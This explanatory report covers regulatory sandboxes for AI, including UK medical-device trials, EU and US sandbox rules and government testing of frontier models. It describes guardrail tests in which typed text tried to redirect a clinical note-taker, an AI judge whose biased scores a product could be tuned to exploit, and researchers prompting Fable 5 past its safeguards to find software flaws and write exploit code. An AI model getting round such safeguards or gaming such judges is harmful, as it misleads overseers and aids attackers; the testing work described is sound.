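The first setting is an expert workshop, which the MHRA calls a "simulation" although it involves no simulated environment. Regulators, clinicians, engineers and patient representatives discuss what should happen in a set of scenarios. In the virtual setting, the firm runs the product on prepared data. In the real-world setting, it runs the product where people would use it, but without affecting anyone's care.

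In phase 2, the MHRA defined "real-world" testing as testing with retrospective or synthetic data. It stressed that this was not a clinical investigation, a formal study that tests a device on patients. Three of the seven phase 2 products went through virtual and real-world tests as well as a workshop, while the other four had only a workshop.

### TORTUS: a note-taker in shadow mode

TORTUS is an *ambient scribe*, a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Clinicians must review the draft before saving it. The firm, also called TORTUS, wanted to know how often the drafts went beyond record-keeping and included content that could influence a diagnosis or treatment. Under UK rules, software that supports clinical decisions may belong in a higher risk class than software that only keeps records.

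The firm tested two safety mechanisms it had already built into the product. The Context Guardrail checks any extra text the clinician types and is meant to block instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. The Shell compares the draft with the transcript and the typed text, then removes or rewrites anything they do not support.

The TORTUS chapter of MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) describes the shadow trial. A separate system took a copy of each transcript and produced four versions of the notes, with each mechanism on or off. It scored them automatically without storing them or showing them to staff. Because every consultation produced all four versions, differences between patients could not explain differences between the versions.

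To score a note, the system split it into short chunks and searched the transcript for support for each one. It passed unsupported chunks to another language model, GPT-5.2, which checked whether the text would change a diagnosis, would change a prescription, or could plausibly affect clinical decisions in any other way. If any of these applied to even one chunk, the whole note counted as out of scope.

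| Mechanisms switched on | Virtual test: notes out of scope | Real consultations: notes out of scope | Real consultations: chunks with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% | 97.0% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% | 97.1% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% | 99.0% |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 98.9% |

The Shell worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail worked in the virtual test but had no statistically significant effect on real consultations. MHRA attributes the fall from 39% to 20% to active guardrails, but the rate with the Shell alone was slightly lower, at 17%.

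TORTUS tested for significance on the average share of each note's chunks that the judge flagged, which fell only from 2.9% to 2.8% with the Context Guardrail. The 30% figure seems to contradict the test result because it uses a different measure, which suggests that the Guardrail prevented almost a quarter of the out-of-scope notes.

The 30% may also be a misprint. If each note scores 0 or 1, and a share *p* score 1, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For 30% this is 0.46, but the case study gives 0.49, which fits a share of about 38% to 43%. The other seven entries in its two tables fit the formula. If the true figure is about 40%, the Guardrail made no visible difference to real notes on either measure.

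The likely reason is that real clinicians were not attacking the system. In the virtual test, TORTUS tried to change the model's behaviour in every consultation by adding text, such as a request to include the most likely diagnosis. In real use, clinicians typed extra text in only 15% of consultations, so the Guardrail had nothing to check in the rest. It also had no significant effect in the 87 consultations where they did type something.

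The trial shows that the Guardrail does little for ordinary notes, but the trial was too small to show whether the Guardrail is worth keeping for rare misuse. Even if none of those 87 clinicians attacked the system, the rule of three means the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of consultations with typed text. TORTUS processed 53,681 consultations in one week of the project, and at that rate about 270 of them would have contained an attack.

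With both mechanisms on, precision was 0.989: the transcript or the typed text supported 98.9% of an average note's chunks. This is compatible with a 20% rate of out-of-scope notes because a note has many chunks. If a note has 20 chunks and each independently has a 98.9% chance of being supported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is about 20%. A buyer who saw only the precision figure could underestimate how many notes need correcting.

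The out-of-scope rate, however, may make the product look more like a diagnostic tool than it is. With neither mechanism on, about 3.0% of an average note's chunks were unsupported and the judge flagged 2.9%, so it seems to have flagged nearly all the unsupported chunks. The judge's third question was broad enough to allow this. In one example, the note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. This error could be harmful, but it is not a diagnosis. In the virtual test with both mechanisms on, only 0.3% of notes had unsupported text that affected a diagnosis, and 1% had unsupported text that affected a prescription.

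The 39% figure also comes from a version of the product without its usual protections. The 20% figure is closer to what clinicians would have seen in normal use, before making any corrections. Clinicians never saw the test versions in shadow mode, so the trial could not measure how many of the errors they would have caught, and it did not compare the drafts with notes clinicians wrote themselves. Some of the MHRA's expert advisers wanted fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription.

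The trial still revealed something the virtual test had missed: accuracy varied much more from note to note in real consultations, probably because of poorer sound, different templates and different habits among clinicians. The virtual data help to explain why the earlier test missed this. They came mostly from consultations that actors, students and clinicians had staged or written. Infections were heavily over-represented, while heart and circulatory conditions were the most common in real use. Some of the virtual data had no audio, so TORTUS could not test transcription and note-writing together.

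### SmartGuideline and OncoFlow: answers from trusted documents

In the pilot, the company AutoMedica tested whether a language model makes fewer things up when it has to draw on trusted documents. Its product, SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions using *retrieval-augmented generation*. The system searches a store of approved documents, which held national clinical guidelines and information on medicines, then gives the relevant passages to the model to write the answer.

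Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which one they were using, and people checked the answers. With 436 questions each, SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations and ChatGPT-4o produced 23. By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true hallucination rate could still be as high as 0.7%.

Only seven of the 23 hallucinations involved factual errors. Others were broadly correct but did not match the source, or cited the wrong guideline. The other system made all seven factual errors. If the two systems were equally likely to make such errors, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so SmartGuideline's advantage probably extends to medical accuracy. But the questions came from the same kinds of documents that SmartGuideline searches, and doctors on a ward will also ask about things those documents do not cover.

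Avoiding hallucinations meant that an earlier version failed to answer 35 of 413 questions (8.5%), while ChatGPT-4o answered all 80 it was given. AutoMedica reduced this to five of 436, but the wording of a question still affected whether the system answered. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". AutoMedica considered these failures safe because a missing answer cannot mislead anyone. That seems too generous, since a doctor who gets no answer may have to guess or lose time looking elsewhere.

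AutoMedica also asked 1,000 questions ten times each to see whether the answers changed. The answers scored 97% on one measure of similarity in meaning. This kind of measure can miss the differences that matter most in medicine, because two answers that differ only in a drug's dose will score as almost identical.

The MHRA recommended that future guidance encourage retrieval, but retrieval does not always eliminate hallucinations. OncoFlow, another pilot product, gathers information for the meetings at which specialists plan cancer treatment. It also used retrieval, and had a hallucination rate of 3.4%. Testers found that it tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps.

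OncoFlow's developers had expected a trade-off between simple software that is easy to explain and language models that perform better. But the simple software did so badly at extracting information from medical reports that it was not a realistic alternative, while the best language model reached about 90% accuracy. The developers then looked for ways to make the language model easier to understand. In a survey of 16 clinicians, 75% said that understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without it.

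### Philips: when AI checks AI

Philips was developing AutoImpression, a tool that writes the summary at the end of a radiology report. To test it on a wider range of conditions, the company used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic reports. A language model also wrote summaries, and another scored them for accuracy, clarity, completeness and *groundedness* (whether the report supports the summary).

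This made the test partly circular. If the model that writes the summaries and the model that evaluates them have learned the same error, the evaluation will miss it. Adding more synthetic reports will not reveal the error and may make testers more confident in a wrong result.

Philips asked two radiologists to check the judge's scores for 70 pairs of reports and summaries. They agreed with 84% of its scores for clarity and 75% for accuracy, but only 65% for completeness. The judge also gave higher scores to summaries that recommended further action, even when the recommendation was inappropriate. For example, the radiologists objected to recommendations for surgery, which radiologists don't normally make. A developer who tuned a product to raise this judge's scores could therefore make its summaries worse.

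According to MHRA, the public hospital records on which Philips based its reports were also in the training data for the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model might therefore have performed better on them than on records it was not trained on.

When the two radiologists compared synthetic reports with real ones, their scores showed almost no useful agreement, perhaps because they had too little training in the scoring system. Planting known errors is a better check because the testers already know the right answer. Philips did this by swapping left for right or one organ for another in some reports. MHRA concluded that the judge still needed work to identify clinically significant errors.

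TORTUS's trial also relied on an AI judge. The firm had planned for workshop participants to write a checklist that clinicians would apply to a set of notes, but the workshop did not produce one. Bias in the judge would affect TORTUS's main comparison less, because the same judge scored every version of each note, but the absolute rates of 39% and 20% depend heavily on how the judge scores.

### What the expert workshops added

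Firms cannot answer some regulatory questions by measurement. Numan, an online health company, regards Nu, its AI coach for people on a weight-loss programme, as a wellbeing product that does not need approval as a medical device. It wanted to know which new features would mean that Nu did need approval.

Participants at a February 2026 workshop thought that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day was normally lifestyle advice, but could be medical advice for someone taking obesity drugs. They were also more inclined to see Nu as a medical device once it explained a person's own blood tests. They paid attention to the product's disclaimers and wording when they discussed it in the abstract, but cared much more about what it did when they had concrete scenarios. A regulator that reviews only a firm's description could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that tries the product.

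MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* notes that if strict safeguards make a regulated product refuse too many requests, patients may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that will answer them. Participants wanted such chatbots to stop giving medical advice, but the MHRA has no authority over products that are not medical devices. A firm that measures only how often its own product gives unsafe answers will miss the harm to users who leave.

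Octopath, which examines tissue samples for signs of cancer, showed a problem with using pathologists' findings as the standard of comparison. Its developers said it found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra cells really were dividing. A test that assumes the pathologists are always right counts every extra cell as an error, so it lowers a system's score for finding dividing cells that the pathologists missed.

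Other workshops considered monitoring after release, as the pilot had done with FAMOS. Eye2Gene helps diagnose rare inherited eye diseases, for which there are few patients and often no certain diagnosis to check against. DeepX AI assesses skin lesions, and its overall accuracy could hide poor results on darker skin. Both cases led the MHRA to recommend that firms base alarm thresholds on how much a change could harm patients, not only on whether it is statistically detectable.

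The workshops were more useful for identifying questions than for answering them. Participants did not agree on where TORTUS's note-taking ends and decision support begins. MHRA calls the pilot's workshop findings exploratory because it had no structured method for analysing them.

### What participants thought of the Airlock

The University of Nottingham evaluated the pilot through observation, surveys and 29 interview sessions with 25 people. Firms said that they would have had to do much of the testing eventually, and that the Airlock made them do it sooner. They valued direct contact with regulators and experts, but several thought the timetable was too short to study their problem fully.

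The research agency Woodnewton evaluated phase 2 and also found participants very satisfied, especially with the chance to speak openly to the regulator. They complained, however, about the administrative burden, unclear terms and inefficient meetings. The phase allowed six months for working with the firms, but the Airlock's technical experts thought testing alone should take six to 12 months.

A longer trial would let researchers study slow changes, such as growing over-reliance. It need not delay a product, because a firm does not have to complete the Airlock before selling. NHS staff, for example, were already using TORTUS throughout its trial. A longer trial would mainly take more of the firm's staff time and the MHRA's budget.

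The most consistent demand was for guidance. One participant told Woodnewton that "the real value will come" when the lessons turn into guidance and regulation. Both evaluations relied largely on participants' opinions, so they are better evidence that the Airlock helped participants than that it made any product safer.

### What a firm has at the end

A firm that completes the Airlock leaves with test results, advice and a published case study, but not approval to sell its product. It must still follow the normal route to market. For Class I, the lowest risk class, the manufacturer declares that its own product complies. For Class IIa and above, an independent organisation called an approved body must assess the product.

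TORTUS was a Class I device during its trial. It gained Class IIa certification on 24 June 2026, about two weeks after the MHRA published its phase 2 report, according to TORTUS's *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa* (2026). iatroX's *TORTUS Becomes the First UKCA Class IIa Ambient Voice Technology* explains that the approved body Scarlet granted the certification and that clinicians must still check every output. The Airlock work may have helped the firm prepare, but neither account shows that it shortened the assessment.

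Firms can nevertheless advertise their participation. TORTUS's *Clinical AI, grounded in science* says that the company "co-developed the regulatory pathway" for ambient scribes with the MHRA. The MHRA says the case studies are the firms' own views and not its policy. A hospital choosing a scribe should therefore ask for the certificate and the test results rather than treat a place in the Airlock as an endorsement.

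In July 2026, the MHRA published guidance on products that use ambient voice technology, according to the references in *One note in three* (2026), a paper on AI scribes. The Airlock may have contributed to the guidance, since TORTUS had just finished testing such a product there.

The MHRA launched phase 3 on 6 October 2026. Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026) reports that the government will provide £1.2 million a year until 2029, which should make longer trials possible. MHRA's *AI Airlock* invites applications on monitoring devices after release and overseeing them throughout their use. Device manufacturers, developers of related tools and academics can all apply, so researchers with no product to sell could run some of the next trials.

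## What rules regulatory sandboxes relax, and whether firms reach the market sooner

A firm in the UK's AI Airlock gets the regulator's advice but has to follow the same rules as its competitors. Some other regulatory sandboxes protect firms from fines, and a few suspend a rule for the length of a test. Supporters expect this relief to bring products to market sooner, but the best evidence is about how much money financial firms raised, not how quickly they launched.

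### Advice, protection from fines, agreements and waivers

*Advice* is the weakest form of relief. The regulator explains how the rules apply to a product, which can save a firm legal fees and prevent mistakes in development, but a firm that breaks a rule still risks every penalty. *Protection from fines* removes one of those penalties, but the firm must still follow the rule. In a *tailored agreement*, the regulator and the firm negotiate terms for a single product, such as a lower fine or time to correct a violation. A *waiver* is the strongest form, because the rule stops applying to the firm during the test.

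| Form of relief | What changes for the firm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | It learns how the regulator reads the rules | The UK's AI Airlock |
| Protection from fines | It avoids fines if it follows the regulator's guidance | The EU AI Act |
| Tailored agreement | It gets terms written for its own product | Utah's agreements with AI firms |
| Waiver | A rule does not apply to it for a set time | The proposed US SANDBOX Act |

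One sandbox can offer several forms of relief. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) designed its original scheme to include individual guidance, letters promising no enforcement action, and waivers of its own rules, but it could not waive an Act of Parliament. Regulators can usually relax only the rules they wrote themselves or those that legislators have let them relax, so the form of relief often depends on who made the rule.

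Some financial regulators will relax rules case by case, others will not, and others do not state a policy, according to *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025). Ahern suggests that such waivers make more sense where governments are still working out what the rules should be, as in parts of the energy sector. The EU already has a law written for AI, and firms mostly need help applying it.

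It seems right to distinguish rules that are unclear from rules that plainly forbid a product. Advice may solve the problem when a firm does not know what a rule means, but it can only confirm a clear prohibition. The EU has not been consistent, however. Ahern points out that the European Commission has proposed temporary, adapted rules for testing new medicines, and she wants a convincing reason for treating AI differently.

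### Getting into an EU AI Act sandbox

The EU's scheme is voluntary and open to more than high-risk systems (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *Testbed Europe*, 2026). The AI Act places the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as filtering job applicants. Firms with high-risk systems have the most to gain from a sandbox, because before selling a system they must show that it meets requirements on matters including accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

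On 10 November 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for all AI Act sandboxes. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, reproduces the recitals, which explain the rules' purpose. Authorities first check whether an applicant is eligible and then compare projects. They consider the legal or practical difficulty the firm faces, how much regulators and other firms could learn, the public benefit, and how new and mature the system is. A new safety measure can count as innovation, so a firm does not need a new kind of model.

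Rejected applicants can appeal, and the authority must give reasons for its decision. Small firms have priority if they meet the criteria and have an office or branch in the EU. They should take part for free unless their project creates exceptional costs, which the authority must tell them about in advance. The authority can charge larger firms the actual cost of the services.

### From the sandbox plan to the exit report

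Suppose a small firm has built a system that ranks job applicants, but is unsure how to show that the rankings are fair or how much a recruiter must do for human oversight to be meaningful. Once the firm is admitted to the sandbox, it and the authority agree on a *sandbox plan*, which sets out the project's objectives, the safeguards and the help the authority will provide. The plan might be to test the system on old applications first and then on current ones, with recruiters still making every decision.

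The 2026 amendments to the AI Act simplified this step. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) now requires the sandbox plan to include the plan for any testing in real conditions. Data protection authorities must take part when a system processes personal data, as the hiring system would. This adds another organisation to the meetings but reduces the risk that one regulator will approve a test and another will later object to it.

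The authority supervises the tests and can refer the firm to the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities for equipment. If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that nobody can adequately reduce, the testing should stop. A narrow exception in the AI Act lets some public-interest projects reuse personal data, but Ahern doubts it will attract many firms because its conditions may be burdensome.

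When a firm finishes its time in the sandbox, the authority gives it an exit report. Market regulators and the independent bodies that assess products must take the report into account favourably, with the aim of speeding up their work "to a reasonable extent". That phrase sets no deadline, so a firm cannot know how much time the report will save.

The report also gives no *presumption of conformity*, a legal status under which authorities treat a product as compliant unless there is evidence against it. Firms can get that status by following the official technical standards for the relevant requirements, so standards could be a better route than the sandbox for some firms. But the standards have been late, and EU legislators say the delay has made compliance harder than expected. Sandboxes may therefore be most useful before the standards are ready.

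Some researchers want the exit report to carry a presumption of conformity, so that assessors would not have to repeat work the authority had already supervised. Others worry about *risk-washing*, in which a firm uses its place in a sandbox to make a product look safer than the tests justify. Ahern describes a middle course planned in Luxembourg, where the sandbox would give "an assurance of compliance" but leave certification to the usual assessors. A presumption limited to the requirements the firm tested might save time at less risk. In the hiring example, it could cover the fairness tests but not cybersecurity.

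### Fines and damages

A firm that keeps to its sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the AI Act. If another regulator actively supervises the project and gives guidance on its own law, the firm is also protected from fines under that law. For the hiring system, involving the data protection authority could therefore be an advantage as well as a burden.

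A firm can still break the law while in a sandbox. Ahern reads the Act as protecting firms from fines while leaving their duties in place, and authorities keep their power to order corrections. Consumer, product-safety and equality laws also still apply. The Act directs authorities to use any discretion they have in favour of innovation, but this does not guarantee leniency.

A firm in the sandbox is still liable to people it harms. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports criticism that this liability could discourage developers from joining. For small firms, the liability may matter more than the protection from fines. Their maximum fine for breaching most duties for high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. If that firm's hiring system unlawfully rejected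 100 people and each won €5,000 in damages, the firm would owe €500,000.

There are still good reasons to keep the liability. People who apply for a job may have no real choice about taking part in a firm's experiment, and they lose just as much from an unfair rejection inside a sandbox as outside one. A firm that has to pay for harm also has more reason to stop a harmful test early. Governments could help small firms buy insurance, which would protect the firms without leaving injured people to bear the cost.

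### The new deadline and the sandboxes that exist

Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open an AI sandbox, and they can meet the deadline by sharing one. When negotiators agreed on this later date in May 2026, Spain was the only one of the 27 member states with a working AI sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review. Spain's sandbox had 12 systems.

AI sandboxes have started slowly, even though Ahern counted 19 member states with financial sandboxes in 2024. An AI authority has a wider job than a financial regulator, because it may have to advise on both hiring systems and medical devices, and judge risks to fundamental rights as well as technical faults. Ahern warned that some countries might struggle to find the staff.

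The timetable also makes the protection from fines less useful. The main requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a firm with a hiring system will have only four months to use the sandbox before the requirements apply. A firm that joins before the requirements apply can get useful advice, but it has little need for protection from fines for breaking them.

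Firms will also have more alternatives to national sandboxes. The amendments let them test more kinds of high-risk AI in real conditions outside a sandbox, including AI in some regulated products, if they follow the Act's safeguards. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may open its own sandbox for the systems it oversees. National sandboxes will therefore have to offer something firms cannot get as easily elsewhere, perhaps most importantly quick, reliable answers.

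### The Council recommendation of 4 December 2026

On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. In its recommendation, the Council accepts that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The Council asks countries to set clear terms on who can join, who is liable, how to protect confidential information, and how a product will reach the market afterwards. It also asks them to give authorities a way to stop a trial that goes wrong or looks dangerous.

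The recommendation is not binding and does not change the AI Act. According to Europalov, the Commission intended it for areas that EU legislation on sandboxes did not yet cover. It could still help some AI firms. For example, a company with a delivery robot might get advice on its AI from an AI Act sandbox, but national traffic law might ban the robot from pavements. A national sandbox could exempt the robot during a trial. The recommendation also encourages agreements between countries, so the company might be able to run one trial on both sides of a border.

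Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If several countries safely exempt firms from the same rule, they will have a practical reason to reconsider it. This requires them to record the results, and the recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing them. The Dutch government told its parliament, in a note published in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), that the Commission had not prepared an impact assessment, its usual formal analysis of costs and benefits, for the proposal.

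### Utah's agreements with AI firms

A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with individual firms. An agreement can reduce the fines for a violation or give the firm time to correct it before any penalty. This is more flexible than the EU's scheme because the state can tailor the relief to each product. It also gives officials more discretion and makes it harder for competitors to tell whether they would get the same terms.

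In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health company whose AI system renews prescriptions for common long-term conditions. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excluded some riskier medicines, such as those for pain management.

Doctronic had given the state a comparison of its system with doctors on 500 urgent-care cases. Their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of the cases. The result is encouraging, but treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing prescriptions, where the hardest part may be noticing that a patient's health or other medicines have changed. The system and the doctors could also have agreed on a wrong plan.

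The review period is a sensible safeguard because the system gets more freedom only after it has done the real task. But 250 renewals are too few to rule out rare errors. Even if doctors found no serious mistakes in them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. Doctors could keep reviewing a random sample after the first 250, which would also show whether performance got worse over time.

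### The proposed SANDBOX Act

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would go further than Utah's scheme and apply to federal regulations. A firm could ask for a waiver or modification of a regulation that hindered its AI product. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed for a total of up to ten years.

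Cruz argues that many federal rules predate modern AI and keep useful products off the market for reasons that no longer apply. For example, a rule might require a person to carry out an inspection that a machine could do better. Waivers would let firms try such products, and the results would show Congress which rules to change. Cruz also argues that firms would not escape oversight, because they would have to explain how they would control the risks and would still have to obey other laws.

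An important objection to these waivers is that regulations exist to prevent harm, while a court can only compensate people afterwards. Money is a poor remedy for a failed aircraft part or a wrong dose. Ten years is also very long for an experiment. By then a firm might have millions of customers, and restoring the rule would disrupt its whole business. The science policy office running the waivers might also lack the expertise of the specialist agencies that wrote the rules.

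These objections are strongest against long waivers of safety rules and much weaker against a six-month waiver of a paperwork requirement, where a failed experiment does little damage. A better version of the bill might therefore set shorter waivers for rules that prevent more serious harm, and require evidence from a small trial before each renewal.

### Whether sandboxes save time

A sandbox brings a product to market sooner only if it saves more time later than it adds at the start. Suppose a firm spends six months in a sandbox, four of them on tests it would have had to do anyway. The sandbox has added two months, so the firm gains time only if the later assessment is more than two months shorter. A firm that can develop other parts of its product during those two months loses less.

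The most useful evidence comes from the UK's financial sandbox. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche compared firms that entered the FCA's scheme with similar firms that did not, before and after entry. They also used differences in when the FCA admitted each group of firms. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards than the comparison firms, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and obtain patents.

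The researchers attribute the extra funding partly to better information. Investors find it hard to judge a new financial firm, and the regulator's willingness to work with it reassures them. Lower regulatory costs may also help. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make a sandbox valuable to a young firm running out of money.

But a firm that raises more money doesn't necessarily launch its product sooner. Extra capital might let it hire people and finish sooner, or keep going for longer without finishing. If investors only moved their money from firms outside the sandbox to firms inside it, total innovation might not change. To measure speed, researchers would have to record when each firm began development, applied for authorisation, received it and gained its first customers.

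Ahern cites research comparing countries that links the opening of financial sandboxes to higher venture investment, but governments may open sandboxes because their financial technology sectors are already growing. She also notes that policymakers have reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increase competition, and that little research exists on their overall effects.

The FCA now has services specifically for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power and data for early experiments, and AI Live Testing supports firms that are ready to try a system in real markets. The first firms in AI Live Testing included established banks such as NatWest and Santander. For these banks, the time from first test to general use would be a better measure of success than funding, because a large bank does not need a sandbox to attract investors. The number of systems that a bank changed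 or abandoned because of what it learned would also be informative.

Spain's AI authority drew on its sandbox to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025, Marcelin reports. Firms that never took part can use them too, and if the guidelines save many firms a few weeks each, the total could exceed any time saved by the 12 participants. But neither the guidelines' publication nor the number of participants shows whether any firm reached the market sooner.

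### Why successful participants prove little

Regulators choose promising firms for their sandboxes, so those firms would often do better than others even if the sandbox had no effect (*selection bias*). In its first call for applications, Spain based 20% of the selection score on how innovative or technically complex a product was. The AI Airlock looks for firms that are ready to run a trial. Both criteria are reasonable, but they make it hard to measure what the sandbox adds.

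In a hypothetical sandbox, 100 firms apply. Forty are strong, with an 80% chance of reaching the market within a year, and 60 are weak, with a 30% chance. The regulator chooses 30 strong firms and 10 weak ones but gives them no useful help. About 68% of the chosen firms will reach the market within a year, compared with 38% of the rejected ones. A press release could truthfully report this gap of roughly 30 points, even though it came entirely from the regulator choosing stronger firms.

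The study of the FCA's sandbox reduces this problem by comparing firms that entered at different times, since the later entrants also passed the regulator's selection. This comparison cannot remove the problem completely, because a firm might apply when it is about to seek investment, and its funding would then have risen around that time anyway.

A lottery would give a clearer answer. When an authority has more suitable applicants than places, it could choose at random among those with similar scores, then track both the firms it admits and those it turns away. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share that reach the market within a year, researchers would need about 97 firms in each group, far more than the 12 in Spain's first sandbox cohort.

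The EU could solve this by combining results. If each of the 27 member states admitted 12 firms, there would be 324 participants, more than enough for a comparison of that size. The Commission's new rules already provide for a joint evaluation of the sandboxes by the Commission and the member states' representatives, possibly through an independent body. The Commission and member states would need to start collecting the same dates from every applicant, including rejected ones, before most of the sandboxes open.

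### Capture, unequal access and paperwork

Officials who spend months helping a firm may come to adopt its point of view. Economists call the extreme case *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. An AI Act sandbox creates this risk because the same authority may advise a firm and later enforce the law against it. Countries could also compete to attract companies, and Marcelin warns that firms might pick the least demanding sandbox.

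Defenders reply that regulators need close contact with firms to write sensible rules. The EU also has some protections against capture. Common criteria and templates limit how far one country can lower its standards, other regulators join projects that concern their laws, and separate assessors still handle certification. Publishing exit reports would also let outsiders see whether an authority had been too generous. But the AI Act allows publication only if both the firm and the authority agree, so embarrassing reports may be less likely to appear. A short public summary of every project, with trade secrets removed, would be a better safeguard.

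Access is unequal partly because sandboxes have few places. The AI Airlock, for example, turned away most applicants. Ahern cites World Bank research that found sandboxes use a lot of resources to help a few firms, while *innovation hubs*, which answer firms' questions without supervising a trial, can help many more. A regulator with a small budget should probably open a hub first and keep its sandbox for questions that require a test.

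Small firms may also struggle to use the places reserved for them. The EU scheme gives them priority and free entry, but they still need someone to write the application, prepare documents and attend meetings. If that work takes 300 hours, it would occupy one person for about two months, which is much harder for a start-up to manage than for a bank. Participants in the Airlock made a similar complaint.

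Under the Commission's rules, authorities should limit paperwork by using common templates, changing them only when strictly necessary and without adding to the burden on firms. The AI Act also lets small and medium-sized firms complete their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the independent assessors must accept. The July amendments extended this option to somewhat larger firms. These measures could save firms significant time if they can reuse their sandbox documents in the later assessment, but firms will have to redo the work if assessors ask for the same information in a different format.

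## Government testing of frontier models before release

US officials began testing frontier models to get early warning if a new model could help someone attack the country, whereas firms join regulatory sandboxes to get a regulator's help. Five developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. In June 2026 the government also interrupted the launch of new models from two of those developers, and critics now ask whether voluntary testing has in effect become licensing.

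### CAISI's agreements with five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, which gave NIST access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing.

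Developers often supply models for testing with safeguards weakened or removed. Staff from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluators and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where a weapons scientist could compare a model's answers with secret research, which most private evaluators could not do.

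The developer gets findings but no certificate, and a good result gives it no protection if officials later change their minds.

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. When NIST announced the total, it did not name those models or say how many tests had led to changes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements made no provision for public transparency. CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek's model fell short on accuracy, security and cost, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Keeping an American company's unreleased product confidential is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from working out how often testing finds a serious problem or postpones a launch.

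### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes it as a fundamental change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It would work like this:

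1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model next.

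The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week and still comply with the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A model could therefore spend a month with the government and several more weeks with partners before anyone else can use it.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make a biological virus might not count as covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so it is unclear how much a developer will learn about why its model crossed the threshold. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

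### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

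The government has not published the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests it probably rests on a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often used this power over chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

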